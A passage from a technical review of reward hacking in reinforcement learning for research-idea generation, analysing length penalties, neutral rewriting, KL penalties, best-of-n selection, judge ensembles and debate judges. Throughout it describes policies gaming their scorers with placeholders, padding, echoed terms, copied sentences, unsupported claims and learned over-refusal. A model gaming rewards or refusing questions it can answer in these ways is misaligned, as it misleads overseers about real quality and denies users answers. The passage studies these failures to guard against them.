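An idea of 3,000 characters loses one point, which is a heavy penalty given that training raised the average taste score by only 0.57 to 1.13 points for the three policies for which Gu and colleagues report it. However, the penalty does not apply below 2,000 characters, and the padded answer in the running example has only about 300. Gu and colleagues trained every variant with the length penalty, so its effect is unknown.

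If matches are rare, subtracting such a penalty from a yes/no similarity reward would make the policy learn only about length in most groups. If the scorer rejects all eight answers and one of them is 200 characters over the limit, that answer loses 0.2 points, and standardization turns the difference into an advantage of −2.65. Multiplying the reward by a length factor avoids this, because a rejected answer keeps a reward of zero. Dr. GRPO would also help, because it keeps the advantage in proportion to the penalty.

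Length limits don't prevent short exploits. The placeholder is shorter than any real idea, and GRPO is biased toward short answers once the scorer accepts them. In *ACTG-ARL* (2025), a policy learned to write synthetic scientific abstracts with prescribed attributes, such as the organism and the type of experiment. One of its outputs was little more than a sentence, but it satisfied all eight attributes and received the maximum score. The dialogue researchers also tried a reward based on length, and report that it led to other exploits.

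### Scoring a neutral rewrite

Gu and colleagues added another defense, aimed at persuasive wording. A frozen language model rewrites each idea in plain, restrained prose before the reward model scores it. The rewriter must remove promotional language and unsupported certainty but may not add contributions or evidence. GRPO still updates the policy on the text it originally wrote. Promotional phrases should then earn no reward, because they no longer reach the reward model.

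Gu and colleagues tested the components by removing them one at a time from the policy trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings. Terra then compared ideas from each reduced version with those from the full system on 76 new requests. The full system won 45 comparisons against the version without rewriting, 51 against the version without the taste reward, and 69 against the version without the quality judge.

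The rewriting result is weak evidence. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 31 would occur by chance about 14% of the time. Terra was the only judge, and the reward was also based on its ratings. The two PhD researchers compared the full system with GPT-4.1 and did not rate the reduced versions.

The quality judge clearly made the largest difference. It scores faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence from 0 to 4, and each dimension can lower the policy's reward by up to one point. Its instructions also address the weakness behind the placeholder exploit by forbidding it to invent missing details when it assesses novelty, or repairs when it assesses feasibility. A judge that follows these rules should give a vague idea no credit for a method the reader has to supply. Gu and colleagues did not test these instructions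 separately, so the instructions' share of the gain is unknown.

For an idea-similarity reward, rewriting would help most with the padded answer, because the missing method is easier to notice once the filler is gone. It would barely change the echo, whose technical terms look like content. Rewriting the reference idea in the same way would also remove style differences that affect an embedding scorer.

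A rewriter can introduce errors. The one in *TIGER* is given only the generated idea, so it cannot copy a solution from the reference. But it is a capable model with 27 billion parameters, and it could make a vague proposal more specific while tidying the prose. It could also delete an important qualification along with the hype. Gu and colleagues say that whether rewriting preserves content needs further evaluation.

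## How much does a KL penalty help?

The length penalty and the neutral rewrite in *TIGER* each guard against one kind of exploit, which a developer has to know about first. A KL penalty doesn't require this knowledge, because it lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the starting model in any direction. It relies on the starting model writing few exploits.

### The penalized objective and its optimum

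Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model and $\pi$ the policy. For each question, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favors answers that the starting model rarely writes. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

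$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward.

Suppose that every honest answer earns a reward of 0.3 and an exploit earns 1.0. With a KL penalty of coefficient $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of producing the exploit by $e^{0.7/\beta}$. If the starting model produces the exploit once in a million answers, the exploit makes up half of the optimal policy's answers when this factor is about a million, at $\beta = 0.7/\ln(10^6) \approx 0.05$. An exploit that starts at one in a hundred, as a list or a padded answer might, makes up half at $\beta \approx 0.15$.

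| $\beta$ | Final share of an exploit that starts at 1 in 1,000,000 | Final share of an exploit that starts at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.001% | 9% |
| 0.15 | 0.01% | 52% |
| 0.10 | 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 0.04 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

One exploit is initially 10,000 times as common as the other, but its threshold is only three times as high because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the starting probability. A small change in $\beta$ is also enough to shift the outputs from almost no exploits to almost all exploits.

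A stronger penalty also limits real improvement in the ideas. Suppose a tenth of the starting model's answers are good ideas with a reward of 0.6. With the rare exploit, a $\beta$ of 0.1 works well, because good ideas grow from 10% to 69% of answers and the exploit stays below 0.1%. With the common exploit, the same $\beta$ results in the exploit making up 79% of answers. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 reduces that to 8%, but good ideas then reach only 21%.

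The KL penalty discourages text that the starting model is unlikely to write, whether or not the text is wrong. It penalizes a brilliant idea that the starting model would write once in a million answers as much as an equally rare exploit, and it barely penalizes padding if the starting model often pads. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) fine-tuned a model on published ideas before applying reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model often restated the research goal in cleaner prose without saying how to carry it out. A penalty measured from that model does little to discourage such vagueness.

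With a yes/no scorer, every accepted answer has the same reward and gets the same factor, so for any one question the optimum keeps the mix of accepted answers from the starting model. If 21% of accepted answers were true matches at the start (the earlier estimate for the single-call judge when 2% of ideas match), that share stays the same at every $\beta$, although the penalty does affect how often the scorer accepts an answer. Actual training can make the mix worse, because an exploit that the policy learns on one question carries over to others.

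### Published coefficients

The few systems that train models to propose research ideas use small KL coefficients or none. The table also includes *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), whose question-answering experiment is discussed below. It uses GRPO's default coefficient of 0.04.

| Work | Reward | $\beta$ | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salimi and colleagues | Yes/no match with the reference idea | 0 (no KL term in the printed loss) | 8 |
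| He-Yueya and colleagues | Similarity to the reference idea, 1 to 10 | 0.001 | 8 |
| Kale and colleagues | Predicted citation impact, 0 to 5 | 0.01 | 4 |
| Pham and colleagues | Share of sentences that the sources support, 0 to 1 | 0.04 | 8 |

The KL penalty that He-Yueya and colleagues call conservative would be too small to offset the gain from the exploit in the worked example. A policy that always gave the one-in-a-million exploit would have a KL divergence of 13.8. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, it would lose 0.014 points of reward to the penalty and gain 0.7 from the exploit.

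These values are not directly comparable with the example, partly because GRPO divides the rewards in a group by their standard deviation $\sigma_r$ but does not divide the penalty. This has the same effect as shrinking $\beta$ to $\beta\sigma_r$. If the scorer accepts one answer out of eight, $\sigma_r$ is 0.33, and a $\beta$ of 0.04 acts like 0.013. If a graded scorer gives eight answers nearly the same score, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the same $\beta$ acts like 0.0004. The penalty is therefore weakest where the scores are nearly equal and the differences between them are most likely to be noise. Dr. GRPO avoids this problem by not dividing by $\sigma_r$.

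The second reason is that the formula assumes training continues indefinitely, while real runs are short, and a policy can't be rewarded for an exploit it never writes. A run of about 38,000 ideas, the size of the smaller one in *Debate as Reward*, has only a 4% chance of containing an exploit that appears once in a million answers. He-Yueya and colleagues trained for 400 steps, each with 64 questions and 8 answers per question. That makes about 205,000 ideas, which raises the chance to about 18%. An exploit that appears once in a hundred answers would probably turn up within the first dozen groups of 8. A short run may therefore protect against rare exploits better than a small penalty does. This protection fails if the policy can reach the exploit gradually, for example by adding a few more expected terms at a time until it writes the echo.

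Kale and colleagues' results show how far a policy can move at a $\beta$ of 0.01. The share of ideas that a majority of three LLM judges said had impact rose from 31% for the original model to 52% after reinforcement learning. The description of one of the trained policy's published ideas, a method for detecting faked faces, includes a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets, although nobody had run an experiment. The judges' scores can't show how much of the gain came from claims like this one.

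### Heavy tails and other divergences

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also varied the KL penalty in their overoptimization experiments. They found that it did not improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from the starting model. The penalty only made the policy settle closer to that model, much as stopping the run early would have. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

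Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ falls as $1/t^2$. An answer with a reward of 1,000 then turns up about once in a million answers. A policy that gives it 1% of the time gains 10 points of average reward at a divergence of only 0.08. An answer with a reward of a million turns up once in $10^{12}$ answers, and a policy that gives it once in 10,000 answers gains 100 points at a divergence of 0.002. Larger errors can keep increasing the gain while the divergence shrinks, so no fixed $\beta$ is large enough to prevent this.

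This argument does not apply directly to idea-similarity scores, because they have an upper limit that no exploit can exceed. But the worked example shows that this limit gives little protection at the values of $\beta$ in use, because the maximum score is already far above the average score of an honest answer.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing the KL divergence with the $\chi^2$ divergence, which for a policy that writes a single answer is

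$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)} - 1.$$

Dividing by the starting probability, instead of taking its logarithm, penalizes rare answers far more heavily. In the worked example, the one-in-a-million exploit reaches half the probability only when the coefficient falls to about 0.0000007, while the one-in-a-hundred exploit does so at 0.007. The two thresholds now differ by a factor of ten thousand. This penalty would guard very well against bizarre text, but it would suppress rare original ideas just as strongly. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it in four settings, none of which involved research ideas.

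### Copying, refusing and writing less

Pham and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test of a KL penalty under GRPO, but on a different task. They trained models to write long answers to questions using retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences in an answer that a checking model judged the passages to support. As with idea similarity, a scorer compares the policy's text with a reference text, but here the policy has the reference in its prompt and can copy it.

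Copying pays because the checker almost always accepts a copied sentence. If $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences in an answer, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the checker supports, the reward is

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

Whenever $s_c$ exceeds $s_a$, copying more raises the reward even if the model's own sentences become no more reliable. In Qwen3.5-9B's answers before training on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the checker rejected sentences the model wrote itself 3.7 times as often as sentences it copied.

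The next table shows how training changed this model. A sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column gives the percentage of the expected short answers that appear in the text.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
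|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Plain GRPO taught the model to copy a sentence and stop. With the KL penalty, copying stayed level, but the model refused more than twice as often and wrote shorter, emptier answers. On two harder question sets it had not trained on, it refused about 45% of the time, compared with 4% to 7% before. A smaller Qwen model refused more than 70% of these questions. By contrast, two Llama models under the same penalty copied more and refused slightly less than before.

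In Pham and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty prevented the larger Llama model from collapsing but still allowed milder shortcuts. Without the penalty, the model ended up writing sentences such as "A film was made" for a reward of 99.8, and its text contained only 0.5% of the expected answers. With the penalty, its text contained 34.5% of them, almost the same as before training. Pham and colleagues conclude that the penalty only moves the problem from one shortcut to another, but this understates the benefit of preventing the collapse.

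The increase in refusals fits the formula for the optimum. At a $\beta$ of 0.04, a reward advantage of 0.04 multiplies the odds of a kind of answer by 2.7, and the odds of a refusal on ASQA rose by about that factor. Refusals were common enough at the start that the penalty for producing more of them was small. Copied text was even more common, so the formula does not explain why the Qwen model copied no more than before.

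Overall, training with the KL penalty made the answers slightly worse. Averaged over four models and five sets of questions, the reward rose from 83.5 to 92.7, but two LLM judges preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' answers 43% to 44% of the time, with ties counted as half.

Pham and colleagues argue that no other value of $\beta$ would remove the shortcuts, because at every $\beta$ the optimum favors whatever raises the reward, and a larger $\beta$ shrinks the real gains too. That is true of the optimum, but the shortcuts might shrink faster than the gains. Pham and colleagues trained at only one nonzero value of $\beta$, with a single run per model, so their experiment can't show whether this happens.

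Changing the reward worked better than the penalty did. The paper's method gives a sentence credit only if the passages support it, the model did not copy it, and the question alone does not already support it. It also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers. With $\beta$ still at 0.04, the models copied less than before training, refused less often and wrote more supported sentences of their own. The two judges rated these answers about equal to the original ones, so even this method improved reliability but not overall preference.

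The third condition could carry over to research ideas, though nobody has tested it on them. A developer could run the scorer a second time with the question in place of the reference idea and withhold the reward from any answer that "matches" the question. This would catch the padded answer but probably miss the echo, because "flow-based expressiveness" is not in the question.

### Stopping early

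The easiest way to limit overoptimization is to end the run before the policy finds an exploit or starts using it widely, which requires no change to the reward. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the reward keeps rising throughout the run.

Other measurements showed early signs of trouble in Pham and colleagues' runs. Under plain GRPO, the larger Qwen model's answers shrank within the first quarter of training, and the copied share passed 70% by the middle. With the KL penalty, refusals by the Qwen models rose from the first checkpoint on. A developer who tracked length and refusals would have noticed the problem quickly, but would have had few useful training steps to keep. Salimi and colleagues' failed run had even fewer, because stopping it before the placeholder spread would have left roughly the starting model.

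Training can also be stopped when the policy's KL divergence from the starting model reaches a set limit. In the worked example, a policy that gives the one-in-a-million exploit half the time has a divergence of 6.2, and one that gives the one-in-a-hundred exploit half the time has a divergence of 1.6. A limit of 2 would rule out the first policy and allow the second. Like the penalty, this rule works best against exploits that the starting model almost never writes.

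### Choosing the best of several answers

Selecting the highest-scoring of $n$ answers from an unchanged model also optimizes against the scorer. Pham and colleagues found that, even before any training, picking the best of eight answers by reward increased copying for every model and every set of questions they sampled.

Picking the highest-scoring of $n$ answers limits the optimization pressure, because it can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the starting model. If no two answers have the same score, the KL divergence from the starting model is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.2 for the best of eight. An exploit that always scores highest and makes up one in a hundred of the starting model's answers is picked 10% of the time with ten answers and 63% of the time with a hundred. If it makes up one in a million, it takes about 700,000 answers for it to be picked half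 the time.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as the number of candidates $n$ grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the best $n$ is at the turning point, which they call the hacking threshold. Selecting from more candidates than that does harm.

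An invented case shows the shape. Suppose that an answer's quality equals its rank under the scorer, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, except that the top 1% are worthless exploits. The expected quality of the selected answer is then

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,(0.99)^{\,n+1}.$$

The quality of the selected answer rises from 0.49 with a single answer to 0.81 with nine or ten, then falls to 0.36 with a hundred. Beyond about 70 answers, selection gives a worse result than taking the first answer.

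Khalaf and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds the threshold from a set of answers that have both the scorer's ratings and true ratings. For research ideas, the true ratings would have to come from experts, but a single batch of rated ideas could be enough, since changing $n$ only changes how much weight each rank gets. The batch has to include enough of the highest-scoring ideas, because exploits are concentrated there. The analysis also assumes that no two answers tie, whereas most answers tie under a yes/no scorer. With random tie-breaking, a larger $n$ then only makes it more likely that the selected answer is one the scorer accepts.

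Salimi and colleagues had the trained policy choose the most novel of ten ideas for their evaluation. The policy's judgment of novelty is a second imperfect measure, so selecting on it adds optimization pressure on top of any exploits that training had already reinforced.

Developers can also use sampling to estimate the effect of a given $\beta$ before training a policy. Khalaf and colleagues show that if the $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling is random (one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution), the selected answers follow almost the same distribution as the optimum of the KL objective, at least when scores are spread evenly. More simply, a developer could draw a few thousand ideas from the starting model, weight each by $e^{r/\beta}$, and read the ones with the most weight. If many of them are lists or padded answers, the planned penalty is too weak for that scorer. A KL penalty restrains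 common exploits least, and a sample of this size would contain dozens of examples of a one-in-a-hundred exploit. The sample would almost always miss a one-in-a-million exploit.

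## Are several scorers harder to exploit than one?

A KL penalty does little against an exploit that the starting model already produces often. If a second scorer doesn't make the same mistake as the first, it can give the exploit a low score no matter how common the exploit is, so developers sometimes build the reward from an ensemble of several scorers.

### Rules for combining scores

The simplest rule takes the mean. If one of three scorers overrates an exploit, the mean cuts the error to a third but doesn't remove it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean with two more cautious rules. For $k$ scorers with scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ and mean $\bar R$, these are

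$$R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = \bar R - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i-\bar R)^2.$$

With the minimum, a low score from any one scorer makes the reward low. The other rule subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance, so disagreement between the scorers lowers the reward. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the standard deviation instead. The next table applies all four rules to invented scores.

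| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest match | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.597 | 0.518 |
| Echo that fools one scorer | 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.633 | 0.400 | 0.599 | 0.371 |
| Echo that fools all three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

The mean ranks the echo that fools one scorer above the honest match, while the minimum ranks the honest match higher. Subtracting half the variance from the mean isn't quite enough to correct the ranking, because scores between 0 and 1 have small variances, so the weight $\lambda$ on the variance has to suit the scale. The minimum works only if the scorers share a scale. If one scorer returns cosines that nearly all lie above 0.9 and another returns ratings spread from 0 to 1, the minimum is usually just the rating. None of these rules helps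 against the echo that fools all three scorers.

With yes/no scorers, taking the minimum score requires a unanimous yes, while a majority vote is more lenient. In a debate, the scorers read each other's arguments before a final verdict, so their judgments are no longer separate.

### When scorers share a flaw

If three judges each accept 4% of non-matches and their errors are independent, all three accept a given non-match with probability $0.04^3$, or 0.0064%. Now suppose that all three accept every echo, and that echoes make up 2% of non-matches and so account for half of each judge's errors. If their other errors are still independent, a unanimous vote accepts slightly more than 2% of non-matches, about 300 times as many as before. Adding judges with the same flaw cannot bring the rate below 2%.

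The vote has removed nearly all other errors, so almost every wrong reward goes to an echo, and training keeps reinforcing the same exploit.

A unanimous vote can lower precision. Suppose that 2% of ideas match and that each judge has a recall of 0.49, like the single-call judge, and a precision of 20%. If three judges miss matches independently, they unanimously accept only 12% of the true matches but still accept 2% of the non-matches, so precision falls from 20% to 11%. If they miss the same matches, precision instead rises from 20% to 33%. The vote works best when the judges agree about true matches but mistakenly accept different non-matches.

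For graded scores, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the same limit with a formula. If $J$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the error of their mean has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, four judges are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than 2. In Afrin and Shihab's test with real models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5. This estimate may be too low, because they measured each judge's error against another model's score, and random noise in that score looks like an error that all the judges share.

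Disagreement between the judges does not reveal an error they share. If each judge's error is $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is shared and $u_j$ is individual, averaging shrinks only $u_j$, and disagreement depends only on $u_j$. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores from the judges alone cannot identify $c$. If three judges all rate echoes highly, their scores look the same whether echoes are good ideas or all three judges are wrong. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as expert ratings. A penalty on disagreement therefore misses shared exploits, and it also penalizes good ideas that the judges score differently.

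### Two studies of reward-model ensembles

Coste and colleagues used the same setup as Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model stands in for human judgment. They trained five small reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

When used to select the best of up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score over single models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum score or penalizing variance prevented overoptimization with both kinds of labels, but taking the mean did not prevent it with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning with PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without notably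 lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

This was probably a favorable case for ensembles, since small models trained on noisy labels are likely to make many errors that depend on the seed. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

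Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models worked best. In a summarization task, the summaries they selected scored higher than the starting model's in 90% of cases when judged by a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single models. How the scores were combined made little difference.

Some exploits survived reinforcement learning with every ensemble because all its members scored them highly. An assistant came to write about 50% of its replies as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Policies rewarded for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved to texts far from the training data, where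 all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. An idea-similarity reward can also be expected to encourage lists, copying, padding and vagueness, so a set of similar scorers is unlikely to stop them.

### Are judges from different developers independent?

Evidence is mixed on whether using models from several developers makes errors more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among models that share a developer or a base architecture, and among more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The first result comes largely from multiple-choice questions and the second from judgments of which answer is better, a task closer to scoring ideas. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated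 errors even between LLM judges and another kind of automated judge, and switching to each vendor's higher-tier models did not remove the correlation.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* trained a policy on mathematics problems, using a reward that averaged the log-probabilities that four models from different families assigned to its answer being correct. Averaging logarithms gives each model something close to a veto. If three models assign 0.99 and one assigns 0.01, the result is equivalent to a probability of 0.31, whereas the ordinary mean is 0.75. The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as the policy learned to write in ways that most of the evaluators scored highly. All four evaluators were fairly small, and one was the policy itself. None had the correct answer for comparison, whereas an idea judge has the reference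 idea.

Afrin and Shihab tested judges for selecting answers, not for training, using a weak model that got only 3% of its attempts at grade-school mathematics problems right. Five judges scored 32 attempts at each of 120 test problems. Selecting the attempt with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct attempt. None of the five other ways of combining the scores clearly did better. Using the panel of five instead of a single judge reduced the inflation of the selected answer's score much more than it improved the answer.

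Combining scorers that work in different ways may be more promising. An embedding model cannot fill in a placeholder as an LLM judge can, so requiring a minimum cosine similarity as well as the judge's approval should stop that exploit. The judge can reject the opposite claim and the bare string of terms, which get high similarity scores in the word-count example. The echo could still pass both. Nobody has published a training run that uses such a combination on research ideas.

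### How the debate judge works

Salimi and colleagues use debate to combine several judgments. Two Analysts each list the paper's core methodological elements, leaving out datasets, metrics and evaluation setups. They check which of these elements the generated idea contains and comment on each other's reasoning. An Analyst that changes position has to explain why. An Evaluator that takes no part in the discussion then summarizes both positions and makes its own assessment.

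An earlier version had four roles. A Moderator kept the discussion on methods, one Analyst compared the texts, a Critic looked for gaps and exploits the Analyst had missed, and an Evaluator decided. Salimi and colleagues removed these roles one at a time and also varied the number of Analysts. The last column of the table is calculated from precision and recall, assuming 53 true matches in the benchmark of 177 ideas.

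| Arrangement | Precision | Recall | Non-matches accepted per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four roles without the Critic | 0.897 | 0.322 | 2.0 |
| Four roles without the Moderator | 0.977 | 0.205 | 0.3 |
| Four roles without the Evaluator | 1.000 | 0.033 | 0 |
| Four roles plus another Analyst and Critic | 0.924 | 0.200 | 0.9 |
| Three Analysts and an Evaluator | 0.962 | 0.372 | 0.8 |
| Two Analysts and an Evaluator (final) | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0 |

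Removing the Analyst lowered precision the most (0.780), and removing the Evaluator reduced recall to nearly zero. Salimi and colleagues conclude that a judge needs one role to break the method into elements and another to settle the argument, and that too many critics lead to rejections.

The smaller differences are less certain. The judge with three Analysts wrongly accepted less than one more idea per run than the judge with two, and it found about four more true matches. Four and six Analysts also reached perfect precision, so the figure for three may be chance. Alternatively, an even number of Analysts can split equally, and the Evaluator may treat a tie as a reason to reject. The small difference in wrongly accepted ideas would still matter in training. If only 2% of ideas match, the three-Analyst judge's estimated error rate of 0.6% would reduce its precision to about 55%.

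All roles run on the same model, and the two Analysts have the same prompt. The Analysts differ only in random sampling and speaking order, so they probably share most of their blind spots. Salimi and colleagues did not test a debate between different models.

Debate can also spread an error from one Analyst to the other. In the published debate on normalizing flows, persuasion helped, because a rule requiring both Analysts to accept the match from the start would have rejected it. But an Analyst that mistakes an echo for a real method could persuade its partner in the same way.

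It is also unclear how much the debate adds beyond asking the same model twice. Suppose a developer runs the single-call judge twice and requires both verdicts to be positive. If the two calls' errors were independent, precision would be about 0.99 and recall 0.24, close to the debate judge's 1.00 and 0.30. If both calls always made the same errors, precision and recall would stay at 0.85 and 0.49. Salimi and colleagues ran the single-call judge five times on every item, so they could check which case is closer to the truth, but they do not report this comparison.

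### What a strict judge costs

When 2% of ideas are true matches, the debate judge's recall of 0.30 means that only about 5% of groups of eight provide a learning signal, as calculated earlier. If these rates stayed constant over the 15 epochs of a run, about 49% of the questions would never produce a reward. The match rate should rise as the policy improves, but matches will cluster on the easier questions, leaving the hard ones without any signal.

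Salimi and colleagues argue that missed matches do less harm than false rewards. They report no training runs that differ only in the judge, but the following estimates give their argument some support. Out of 1,000 ideas, the single-call judge would reward about 10 true matches and 36 non-matches. The debate judge would reward 6 true matches and, based on the benchmark, between 0 and 24 non-matches. If it rewarded no non-matches, it would miss about 4 true matches that the single-call judge rewards but avoid about 36 false rewards.

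Sampling more answers per question can make up for the lost rewards. With 13 answers instead of 8, the debate judge would reward a true match in about as many groups as the single-call judge does, roughly 7.6%. But a two-round debate already takes five model calls per idea, or about 190,000 calls for a run of 38,000 ideas, and larger groups would add to that. Extra sampling also doesn't undo the effect of wrong rewards, because it gives the policy more chances to find an exploit.

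The argument assumes that the judge misses matches roughly at random. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows what can happen when the misses are not random. Yue and Vance trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", and "I don't know" earned half the reward of an accepted answer. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that a Llama model answered correctly, but a strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of new questions about former-state capitals it had known. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

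Adding judges did not help. A majority vote of five judges, made equally strict, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two models trained with it refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. In a comparison of four judges, 76% to 88% of each judge's wrong rejections were shared by at least two of the other three. The overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem, because equally strict random rejections produced similar totals.

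Wrong rewards for individual answers, by contrast, had little effect on new questions. The models mostly memorized those answers for the questions on which they had earned the reward. Rewards for the form of an answer did carry over to new questions. In all eight runs, a grader that favored long answers made answers to new questions longer. Padding and echoing are also matters of form, so this result supports Salimi and colleagues' concern about false positives. But the effects of systematically rejecting true matches can spread just as widely, so low recall is safe only if the missed matches have little in common.

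The danger is probably smaller for research ideas, because the policy cannot get a guaranteed half reward by declining to answer. If the judge rejects every answer to a question, all the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't learn to avoid that kind of idea. The policy does learn to avoid that kind when the same group also contains an accepted answer of another kind, which will happen more often as the acceptance rate rises. If a judge regularly missed matches described in mathematical terms, for example, the policy could gradually learn to leave out the mathematics. The debate judge rejected about 37 true matches in the benchmark, and Salimi and colleagues do not report whether these had anything in common.

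## What does refreshing the reference pool change?

Besides adding judges, a developer can change the reference ideas, either by bringing in new papers during training or by comparing each answer with several papers instead of one. Retraining the scorer on the policy's latest outputs changes how the comparison works but leaves the reference ideas the same.

The table gives the expected effect on each problem. These effects are inferred from how the exploits work, and nobody has measured them for research ideas.

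| Problem | New papers, same scorer | Several references per question | Scorer retrained on recent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers memorized for particular questions | Removes it | Little effect | Little effect |
| Fashionable phrases | Helps if the new papers use other phrases | Probably worse | Helps |
| The echo | No effect | Probably worse | Helps |
| Lists and vague answers | No effect | Worse | Helps |
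| Padding and placeholders | No effect | Little effect | Helps |
| Good ideas that differ from the paper | No effect | Helps | No effect if the labels still concern similarity |

### New papers, same scorer

In the smaller training set of Salimi and colleagues, the policy answers each question 120 times, which is enough to learn what the scorer accepts for that question. Using each question once would prevent this but require 4,800 papers instead of 320. A large pool achieves much of the same effect without replacing questions. He-Yueya and colleagues had 10,335 training examples and drew questions from them about 25,600 times, and the policy answered each question about 20 times.

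New papers also weaken phrases that fit the old pool unusually well. Suppose a policy gives the same answer $a$ to every question. Its average reward over a pool $D$ is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{y \in D} s(a,y),$$

where $s(a,y)$ is the scorer's rating of the answer against the reference idea $y$. If $a$ is "use a diffusion model" and diffusion models solve 10% of the problems in the old pool but 3% in the new one, the average falls from 0.10 to 0.03. This works only if the fashions differ. Another thousand papers from the same conference and year would change little.

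If an output $a$ has a high similarity score $s(a,y)$ with every reference $y$, replacing the pool has no effect. The hotel review that Yan and colleagues found and the placeholder in the failed run of Salimi and colleagues both score this way. Replacing the pool doesn't stop the echo either, but that is because the policy builds a new one from the terms of each question.

### When the starting model has already read the paper

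A starting model's original training data may include a reference paper. The model can then match the paper's idea by recalling the text rather than by working the idea out from the question. Researchers call this contamination. Unlike with the exploits, the scorer is correct that the idea matches, so neither higher precision nor an expert's check of the matches would reveal the problem.

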